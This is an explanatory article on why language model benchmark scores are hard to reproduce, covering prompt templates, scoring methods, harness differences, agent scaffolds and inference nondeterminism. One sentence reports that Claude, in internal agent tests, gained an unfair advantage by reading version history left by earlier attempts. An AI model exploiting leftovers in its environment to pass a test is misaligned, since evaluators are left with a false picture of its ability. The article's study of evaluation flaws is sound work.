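# Reproducibility and Cost in Language Model Evaluation, and the Shared Standards Meant to Improve Them

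## What an evaluation run consists of and what it means to reproduce one

Language model evaluation measures what a language model can do by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. Most evaluation relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring answers, and people use it to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers also use them. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), a study of benchmark quality, gives the European Union's AI Act as an example.

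Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. Finding out why takes patience and money. A single careful test of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can cost thousands of dollars.

To run a benchmark, a program called a harness presents the items to a model, collects its outputs and computes the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, treats the benchmark as the "what" of evaluation and the harness as the "how". Many of the decisions that affect a score belong to the "how", and they are easiest to see by following a single question through a run.

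### One question, from dataset to score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one high-school mathematics question, which uses invented units, four daps equal seven yaps and five yaps equal three baps, and the model must find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the correct answer is 40, option C.

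The dataset stores the question, the options and the correct letter. A prompt template turns these into the text the model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues open with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, then give the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:" with nothing after it. The harness can insert worked examples (questions of the same kind with their answers) before the question. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five for each subject so that every model would see the same ones.

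The harness then calls the model, either on local hardware or through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model that a company hosts. The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. It then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

One way to get an answer is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point just after "Answer:" and take the highest as the model's choice. This is likelihood scoring, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it to test GPT-3. The model never writes anything. Some harnesses compare the full text of the options instead of the letters, which means adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option:

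log P(a | x) = Σₖ log p(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of option a. Every term is zero or negative, so a long option tends to lose to a short one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists several corrections in use, including dividing the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes. The choice of correction can change which option scores highest.

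The alternative is generation scoring, in which the model writes a reply and the harness extracts the answer from the text. The result then depends on the decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing each token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and higher values give unlikely tokens a greater chance of being chosen. To extract the answer, the harness typically searches for a pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer". A strict pattern will miss a reply that ends "so it takes 40 daps", which contains the right number but no letter. Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone who has neither the extraction code nor the outputs will struggle to tell whether a model got the mathematics or the format wrong. Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by switching to likelihood scoring, because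 many commercial APIs do not expose the probabilities.

The scorer, the code or model that decides whether an output counts as correct, only compares two letters here. MMLU's official script then computes the share of all questions that the model answered correctly (a micro average). Some teams instead compute the accuracy for each subject and average the 57 results (a macro average), and Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points. The two averages differ because they weight questions differently. Each question counts for 1/14,079 of the micro average, while a question from a subject with 100 questions counts for 1/5,700 of the macro average, nearly two and a half times as much.

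### What an agent task adds

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the usual example of a harder kind of test. It contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file of edits. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a proper fix, while others already passed and should still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes.

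Jimenez and colleagues did not use an agent for their first results. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, the harness put them in the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Evaluators have since moved to agents, which need a scaffold: the program around a model that lets it act, with its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. The model asks to open a file or run a command, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model submits a patch or runs out of allowance. The record of one such attempt, with every action and result, is a rollout. (Terminology varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold.)

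Evaluators also give the agent an isolated environment to work in, often a container, which packages the project with the right versions of the software it depends on. Isolation keeps model-written code away from the rest of the machine and prevents one attempt from affecting the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark is released and advise against tasks that depend on live websites, because their contents change.

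Finally, an evaluation run has limits on time, tokens or the number of steps. An agent that needs forty minutes to fix a bug fails under a thirty-minute limit. Frameworks such as *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for building and running evaluations, let the evaluator set limits for a whole evaluation or for each item.

An agent score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. Anthropic's guide gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the computations behind published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness no agent could reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because several things changed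 at once, the scaffold's contribution can't be determined from these two scores.

### The score as a function

It helps to write down everything that a score depends on. Let m be the model version, I the set of items, c the configuration, v the serving system, g the scorer and X the set of items that the evaluators exclude. The configuration is one complete choice of prompt, examples, decoding settings, scoring method and limits, and for an agent it takes in the scaffold as well. The serving system is the hardware and software that runs the model. For a simple average over items, the score S is then

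S = (1 / |I∖X|) · Σ g(i, yᵢ), summed over the items i in I but not in X,

where the output yᵢ is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on i, m, c and v. Because it is a draw, S can change when nothing on the list has. A further run of the same item under the same configuration is a repeat, and repeats are how evaluators find out how large such changes are.

| Component | In an MMLU run | In a SWE-bench agent run | In a typical results table |
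|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights, or a dated API name | The same | Product name, sometimes with a date |
| Items | 14,079 questions | 2,294 tasks or a smaller subset | Benchmark name, usually the subset |
| Configuration | Template, worked examples, decoding, scoring method | Scaffold, tools, limits on time and tokens | Number of worked examples or name of the scaffold |
| Serving system | Hardware and inference software | The same | Usually nothing |
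| Scorer | Answer extraction and letter comparison | The project's tests | Usually nothing |
| Exclusions | Replies with no readable answer | Crashed or interrupted runs | Usually nothing |

Based on their experience developing lm-eval, a widely used evaluation harness, Biderman and colleagues judge that most papers omit crucial details of their methods. Many papers refer to the setup of an earlier paper, which may not have released code. Papers also often leave out the type of average they used for MMLU, so outsiders have to infer it from the subject scores.

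Excluding runs can change a score by more than the real difference between two models. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and another 10 runs crash. The score is 60% if a crash counts as a failure and 66.7% if the evaluators drop those runs. The published figure depends on the reporting rule, which is the procedure for turning recorded outputs into a score.

Results tables also seldom give a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. Only 22.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined can quantify uncertainty.

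### Four things called reproduction

The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same result with the original team's materials. It uses replicability for cases where the different team gets that result with materials it developed independently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts these definitions and finds that studies of commercial models do not fit either definition well, because the models change and the shared materials are often incomplete. A finer division is more useful for evaluations.

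Rescoring saved outputs is the least expensive check. A second team applies the scorer and the reporting rule to the original replies or rollouts and sees whether it gets the published number. A match confirms that the score follows from those outputs, but it doesn't show what the model would do if asked again.

Scoring the same responses again should give identical results if the scorer is ordinary code, but it may not if the scorer is a language model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a test of this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Rerunning the unchanged judge on the same responses moved the total score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Anyone who relies on individual verdicts would hardly call that a reproduction. Choices made in the analysis can also change a headline result without altering any output. *How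 Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) traces a problem to such choices after its own audit found that a ranking of eight model variants did not fully hold up.

Rerunning the same code produces new outputs. If the new score matches the original within the range expected from chance, this shows that the original score was not due to luck or to something peculiar to the first team's machines. A match is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a bug in the answer extraction would affect both scores in the same way.

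Reimplementing the benchmark from its description tests the description itself. If a team writes its own harness from the description and gets the same score, the description contains everything that matters and the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code. This is hard to achieve. Biderman and colleagues compare passing a benchmark from team to team to a game of telephone, and the details that get lost can be very small. For example, ARC, a set of school science questions, is almost entirely four-option multiple choice, but one question has five options. Three implementations of MMLU gave the same models widely different scores and even ranked them differently. A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the original code, the new code or the description.

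A team can also try to reach the same conclusion with a different test, in which case the scores need not match. If the claim is that one model is better at mathematics than another, it should hold on several mathematics benchmarks with different questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from the social sciences and calls a capability a construct, meaning something that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Different measures of the same construct should converge. Agreement between the tests suggests that the conclusion is about the ability and not one set of questions. If they disagree, it remains unclear whether either score was wrong, since the tests may measure different things.

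### Repeatable and still misleading

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and a test that is not valid can still produce perfectly reproducible scores. τ-bench, for example, tests agents on serving simulated customers, and in one part the agents act as an airline's booking staff. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow to be changed, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It cannot read the ticket rules, but it also changes nothing, which the scorer counts as success on the impossible tasks. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

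An agent that always does nothing gives the same output every time, so it will score 38% again if the evaluation is rescored, rerun, or faithfully reimplemented. Only a different test of customer service would be likely to expose the problem.

SWE-bench shows the error in the other direction. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 tasks as a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. The best scores had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole subset. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct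 fix under any other name fails on every run. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training, which pushes scores up, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Other benchmarks have similar flaws. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven in which an agent could pass the check without completing the task, and seven in which it could complete the task without the ability being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, also found widespread gaps in validity. Better harnesses and fuller records can make scores from flawed benchmarks easier to repeat, and the records may help someone notice the flaws, but fixing them requires changing the benchmarks.

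Repeating an evaluation run means paying for the model's tokens again. When a team does not share its outputs, anyone who wants to check the scoring must first pay to generate new ones. Biderman and colleagues note that API bills fall most heavily on independent researchers, whose checks would carry the most weight. Benchmark creators face budget limits too. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of its tasks in one comparison to save money.

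## How prompts and scoring code change a score

LLaMA-65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7% on MMLU under one code base and 48.8% under another. Both runs used the same weights and questions.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, showed MMLU scores for LLaMA far below those in Meta's own paper, and users wanted to know why. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind the ranking, compares three programs for running MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's creators; HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford University; and the program the leaderboard used, lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

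| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The ranking changed as well. Falcon-40B trails both of these LLaMA models under HELM and the original code, and beats both under lm-eval.

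### Tracing the LLaMA gap

The three prompts differ only slightly. The original code's prompt opens with a line naming the subject. HELM keeps that line and puts "Question:" before the question, while lm-eval drops the line and adds the word "Choices:" above the options. All three programs put five worked examples before the test question.

The programs differ more in what they score. The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM has the model write its answer and checks for the right letter. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of each option's letter and full text together, for example "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

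HELM and the original code gave LLaMA-65B scores within a tenth of a point of each other, although HELM uses generation scoring and the original code uses likelihood scoring. The two methods agree whenever the model's most probable next token is one of the four letters, and five worked examples that each end in a letter make that very likely. They can disagree otherwise, as in Hugging Face's example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". The original code ignores that word and can still mark the answer correct, while HELM marks it wrong.

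So the scoring of full option texts is the most likely cause of most of the 15-point gap. Hugging Face changed several things at once, so its figures can't be used to work out exactly how much of the gap came from scoring and how much from the prompt. A software fault may also have contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, a user reports that the lm-eval version in use mishandled tokenization and lowered LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. Hugging Face lists a different version for its comparison, so it is unclear whether the fault affected the 48.8%. Contributors to lm-eval then changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

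The weakest models in the table scored higher under lm-eval. Under the other two programs, Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A plausible explanation is that a weak model can pick out the answer that reads like a sensible continuation even if it can't yet match an answer to a letter.

Biderman and colleagues compared two prompt styles on ARC, the school science benchmark. One listed lettered options. The other was a cloze prompt, which shows the model only the question, and the text of each option is scored as a continuation. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with the cloze prompt and 25.9% with letters, while Mixtral-8x7B, a much stronger model, rose from 56.7% to 81.3% with letters. Using either style for every model therefore favours some models. Biderman and colleagues also infer that the developers of LLaMA and Mistral used lettered prompts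 for their published ARC results without documenting it, because only lettered prompts reproduced those scores.

### Likelihood and generation on one question

Because the plain sum of log-probabilities favours short options, the usual correction is to divide it by the option's length. For an option a with K tokens and a prompt x, the length-normalised score is

score(a) = (1/K) · Σₖ log p(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁), summed over k from 1 to K.

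EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes two alternatives. One divides an option's log-probability by its number of bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. The other subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the option without the question, so the score measures only how much the question changes it. OpenAI used the second method to evaluate GPT-3 on ARC and two other benchmarks, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason given for choosing those three was that it improved performance.

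An MMLU question that Hugging Face quotes shows how much can depend on the choice. It asks how glucose enters a muscle cell, and the correct answer is A. The model sees the question without the options. The token counts and log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 8 | 37 | −16.0 | −2.00 | −0.43 |
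| B. only in the presence of insulin | 7 | 31 | −10.5 | −1.50 | −0.34 |
| C. via hexokinase | 5 | 14 | −10.0 | −2.00 | −0.71 |
| D. via monocarbylic acid transporters | 9 | 34 | −27.0 | −3.00 | −0.79 |

C, which is short, has the highest sum. Dividing by the number of tokens or bytes makes B the answer, partly because its words are common and predictable. If the same model is instead shown all four options and writes a reply, it can compare them and may well write "A", which generation scoring marks correct as long as the extraction code finds the letter.

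Dividing by tokens also means that two models can get different scores even if they assign the same probability to every piece of text, because models split text into tokens differently. If another model split "via hexokinase" into eight tokens with the same total, C would average −1.25 and score highest. EleutherAI therefore leaves the per-token score out of lm-eval and reports the raw sum and the per-byte score. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that length normalisation frequently over-corrects and favours long answers, and proposes a rule with an explicit assumption about typical answer length.

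### Perplexity

The same ambiguity affects perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, for which lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss is the negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p), with the sum running over all the tokens in the text.

Perplexity depends on whether the total loss is divided by the number of tokens or the number of words. Suppose a model splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens and has a total loss of 3,900. The average loss is 3.0 per token, which gives a perplexity of about 20, or 3.9 per word, which gives about 49. A second model with the same total loss but 1,500 tokens would have a per-token perplexity of about 13.5 and would look much better, though it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by words or bytes avoids this because neither count depends on the model.

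How a harness splits long texts also affects the score. If a text is longer than a model can read at once, the usual method divides it into separate windows and scores each on its own. The first tokens in a window are hard to predict because little text comes before them. Biderman and colleagues point out that this favours models with longer windows, since they need fewer windows to cover the same text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects evaluation results in one format, lists implementation-dependent perplexity scores among the problems its collection reveals.

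### How three packages treat a reply

Packages continued to give different scores after the LLaMA case. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists a gap of about 22 points between the score that Qwen2.5-72B's developers published on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the model's score on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The gap was about 18.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had let reason in writing before it answered.

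Masters and colleagues also read the source code of several packages to see how each would handle the same benchmark. One was GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a model discusses options B and D but never commits to either. OpenAI's package simple-evals searches the reply for a letter in a fixed pattern, finds none, and counts the question as wrong. The GPQA code in lm-eval uses likelihood scoring, so the model writes nothing and cannot hedge. It may well get the point, if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Hugging Face's lighteval counts an empty reply as wrong, even if a content filter blocked the request or the API kept failing.

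Masters and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as three different accuracies from the same reasoning, because simple-evals and lighteval both give zero here and lm-eval does not use the reply. The benchmark still measures different things under different packages. Under simple-evals a model has to give the correct answer in the expected form, while under lm-eval it only has to rank the correct option first.

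On MMLU, simple-evals again searches the written reply, lm-eval compares the probabilities of the four letters, and lighteval requires an exact match with the letter. lm-eval alone has more than a dozen variants of the benchmark. When a prompt is too long for the model, both lm-eval and lighteval cut off the beginning, which usually holds the instructions and the first worked examples. They issue a warning but record the question as an ordinary result. None of the three packages reports how many prompts a model received only in part.

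### How often a comparison reverses

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which model is better, so they may not mind if every score shifts by the same amount. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often the choice of configuration reverses the ranking of two models. They tested three fairly small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five safety-related benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

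They varied the prompt template (four versions), the decoding settings (three), the number of worked examples (none, three or five) and the scoring method (generation or likelihood). Some combinations do not apply, because likelihood scoring does not involve random sampling and CrowS-Pairs allows only likelihood scoring. This left 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, for a total of 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration.

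For two models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the total. The rank-flip rate is

ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|.

If A wins under six of ten configurations, B wins under three, and they tie under one, the rate is 3/10. The rate is zero if one model never wins, and it cannot exceed one half. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models.

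| Benchmark | All configurations | Generation only | Likelihood only | Orderings seen, of 6 possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | not possible | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one pair of models appeared in its less common order in 23 of the 48 configurations. With likelihood scoring alone, the order of the three models never changed. Agreeing on a scoring method would therefore remove many of the reversals on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but not on ToxiGen. This comparison of scoring methods is rough because the generation runs include random sampling and the likelihood runs don't. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models, although one of them appears only with the most random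 decoding setting.

The rate counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of fifty, so it would tend towards one half for two models of equal ability even if configurations hardly mattered. In this case they mattered a great deal, since Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and changing only the scoring method moved it by as much as 46.8 points.

Larger models narrow the range of scores on some benchmarks but widen it on others. Li and colleagues ran bigger versions of Qwen and Yi under a narrow set of four configurations. For Qwen, the range shrank from 21.7 points to 3.7 on ToxiGen but grew from 49.4 to 63.1 on TruthfulQA. The pattern was the same for Yi.

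Bugs in the harness can have effects of a similar size. An audit of Li and colleagues' own code found eight faults. The worst one truncated any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, which removed the question at the end. After the team fixed all eight, one score changed by 50.6 points.

### One model in three packages

In a separate check, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through lm-eval, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect with nominally the same settings: greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-eval, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which the installed version of lm-eval did not include, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a difference of 22.7 points.

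The packages may have drawn different sets of 300 questions, but that alone can't account for the gaps if the draws were random. The standard error is about 2.9 points for a score near 50% on 300 questions, and about 4 points for the difference between two such scores.

Li and colleagues warn against reading these spans as the effect of the package, because the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-eval compares the probabilities of the answer texts, HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the combined texts, and Inspect compares the letters A, B, C and so on. Their prompts also differ. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require rewriting the task definitions inside the packages.

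Li and colleagues conclude from this that disclosing a configuration is not enough to reproduce a score in another package. That is true if the configuration contains only the few settings that papers normally publish. But it should also include the scoring method. By that definition, these were three different configurations, and a full description would have shown the difference before anyone ran the model.

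### The fragility grid

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which tested 12 open-weight models on items from four widely used benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation), MMLU and TruthfulQA. Each model answered the same 3,679 items under 26 configurations. Of these, 24 used generation scoring and combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options. The other two used likelihood scoring with a cloze prompt. All decoding was greedy, so random sampling did not affect the scores.

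Gemma4-31b scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another. Four of the 12 models ranked first under at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b ranked first under 16, with a median lead of 181.5 items, and Qwen3-14b under eight, with a median lead of 98.5 items. Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b each ranked first once, by one item and three items respectively. Mixtral-8x7b ranked eleventh under the reference configuration, which used generation scoring and lettered options in their original order.

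Parupudi goes further and argues that the data give no basis for ordering neighbouring models in the ranking. The argument rests on stable items, which a model gets right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. On the items that were stable for both models, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out. Unstable items accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours.

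This tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Each pair has only 72 to 336 jointly stable items, at most 9% of the total, and these items are far from typical. A stable correct item has to be so easy that the model gets it right with any labels, in any order, and even without seeing the options. A stable wrong item is one the model gets wrong every time, whereas someone guessing at random would miss all 24 generation versions on only about one item in a thousand. The test therefore excludes most items of middling difficulty, which are the ones that can distinguish similar models. If one model answers an item correctly under 25 configurations and another under five, the item strongly favours the first model, but the test discards it because it is unstable for both.

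For example, Llama3.2-3b did not outscore Mixtral-8x7b under any of the grid's 26 configurations, and trailed it by 8.2 points under the reference configuration. But the two models tie on the 230 items that are stable for both, so Parupudi attributes their order to the harness. Since the test fails to separate these two models, it can't show that models with closer scores are equal.

Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable, and acknowledges that the stable sets are small. Parupudi also answers the objection that unstable items are simply hard ones. Items missed every time count as stable, and the items that better separate strong models from weak ones tend to be less stable. The selection problem remains, however, because if the items that separate models are the unstable ones, a test on stable items was always likely to end in a tie. The finding also matters for shortened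 benchmarks, which tend to keep the items that separate models.

Counting how often two models switch order gives better evidence. Gemma4-12b is ahead of Qwen3-14b under the reference configuration but behind it under 21 of the 26 configurations, so their published order is weak evidence of which model is better.

### How much comes from likelihood scoring

All 12 models were trained to follow instructions, and people use them by reading what they write, so an evaluator could reasonably object to testing them on the probability they assign to text they did not write. Parupudi acknowledges this objection and notes that anyone who shares it can drop two of the 26 configurations.

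Dropping them leaves two possible winners instead of four, because Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral lose their only first places. Gemma4-31b's 31% almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring, where it ranked ninth and tenth. With the options in their original order, it scored at least 41% under every generation template.

Gemma4-31b's scores still vary widely when likelihood scoring is excluded. Its best generation score was 88.6%. Under one configuration with numbered options, it ranked below the top two models, the second of which scored 52.5%, so it scored at most 52.5%. Likelihood scoring therefore cannot explain at least 36 of the 58 points.

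Parupudi also ranks the choices by how much they affect the results. On average, models answered 60% of the items correctly under all six option orders, 40% under all four generation templates, and 31% under generation scoring and both likelihood prompts. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. But the likelihood prompts also hide the options, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Parupudi tested no configuration that shows the options and compares the probabilities of the letters, as the original MMLU code does. In the LLaMA comparison, the original MMLU method agreed closely with generation scoring, which suggests that hiding the options may be responsible for much of the effect.

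Answer extraction probably explains part of what is left. The grid limited each reply to eight tokens and counted a reply with no readable answer as wrong. A model that begins "Looking at the four options, the correct" reaches the limit before it answers. The code for lettered options also converts the reply to capitals and looks for a standalone letter from A to D, so it would mistake the word "a" for option A.

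The option labels mostly determined which of the two main winners came first. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations in the two plainer lettered templates, and Qwen3-14b won all six with numbers. The best score was 63% with numbers and 89% with letters, and it is hard to believe that models know so much less when the options are numbered. Parupudi recorded how often no answer could be found but did not separate those cases from wrong answers in the analysis. Without that separation, the grid can't show how much of the range reflects knowledge and how much reflects the form of the reply.

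### One fixed configuration or several

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same configuration. lm-eval takes a milder version of this approach, giving each benchmark carefully chosen default settings that users can change. A fixed configuration adds no expense, and it would have prevented the confusion over LLaMA-65B.

Using a single configuration also favors the models that suit it. Hugging Face considered using whichever MMLU code gave the highest average score, to bring out as much ability as possible. That code would have compared the probabilities of the answer letters, which may help weak models too much by ruling out every answer except the four options. It would also have excluded models whose APIs hide those probabilities. Developers can also train a model to do well in one known format, and evaluators who use only that format can't detect this.

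The alternative is to run several configurations and report the range of scores. Parupudi recommends this, and also reporting the share of items that a model gets right every time. The range shows readers how much a score depends on the setup, but 26 configurations require 26 sets of answers. Adding configurations never narrows the range, and one badly suited prompt can set its lower end. Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card that includes the range, but they concede that a developer who picks the configurations can manipulate it.

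Ranges can also hide a consistent difference between models. In Parupudi's grid, Mixtral-8x7b scored between 47.6% and 66.1%, and Llama3.2-3b between 39.5% and 60.8%. Llama never scored higher than Mixtral under the same configuration, even though the ranges overlap widely. To compare two models, evaluators should run both under each configuration and report how often each one scores higher and by how much.

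A fixed and fully described configuration is enough for tracking many models over time. A claim that one model beats another needs testing under a few more configurations, chosen before anyone sees the results and limited to ways people would actually use the models. In both cases, evaluators should count replies with no readable answer separately.

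## Why the same evaluation gives different results when rerun

A second run can give a different score even with the same prompt and scoring code. Batzner and colleagues checked this by running three older open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and comparing the results item by item with HELM's published records. They found several kinds of disagreement and could explain only some of them.

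### What changed in the HELM rerun

On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product, the two runs each contained 1,000 items with the same identification numbers but had no prompts in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs and picks rows from it with a fixed random seed, a number that makes a random choice repeatable. A newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with the old libraries, which gave the official items, and with the new ones, which gave the items in their rerun. They caught the problem because they matched items by text, whereas matching by identification number would have compared answers to different questions.

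The largest disagreement on shared items came from Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. In the official run, Pythia began every reply with a line break, and HELM was set to cut the text at the first line break, so it recorded empty replies and scored them all zero. The rerun produced non-empty replies, some of which earned points. The official run apparently went through Together.ai, a company that hosts models, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software. This difference probably explains why the replies began differently, though the records don't prove it.

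On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, between 92.0% and 92.7% of the scores matched, depending on the model. The temperature was 1, so some replies should differ by chance. If a run has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

because they can both be right or both be wrong. This makes 92% less impressive than it sounds. A model with a 4% chance on every item would agree with itself about 92% of the time, almost always by being wrong twice. The two runs weren't exact repeats either, since HELM's records hold one reply per prompt and the rerun produced five. Sampling could account for all of the disagreement on WikiFact, but the comparison can't show that it does.

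Smaller disagreements remained elsewhere, mostly for Pythia, which had given different answers to the same items. Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving system but can't tell whether the numerical precision, the tokenizer, the exact copy of the weights or something else was responsible.

### Why setting the temperature to zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero amounts to greedy decoding, which removes random sampling. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, points out that a seed does not control the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

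The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A model's probabilities depend on a huge number of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) can add up a long sum in one piece, or it can split the sum into parts, add up each part and combine the results. The software picks whichever is faster for the amount of work. Servers usually process requests from several users together, as a batch, and the size of the batch affects which method the software picks. Other users' requests can therefore change the order in which the GPU adds the numbers for an evaluator's request.

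The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can swap their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ too.

For its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

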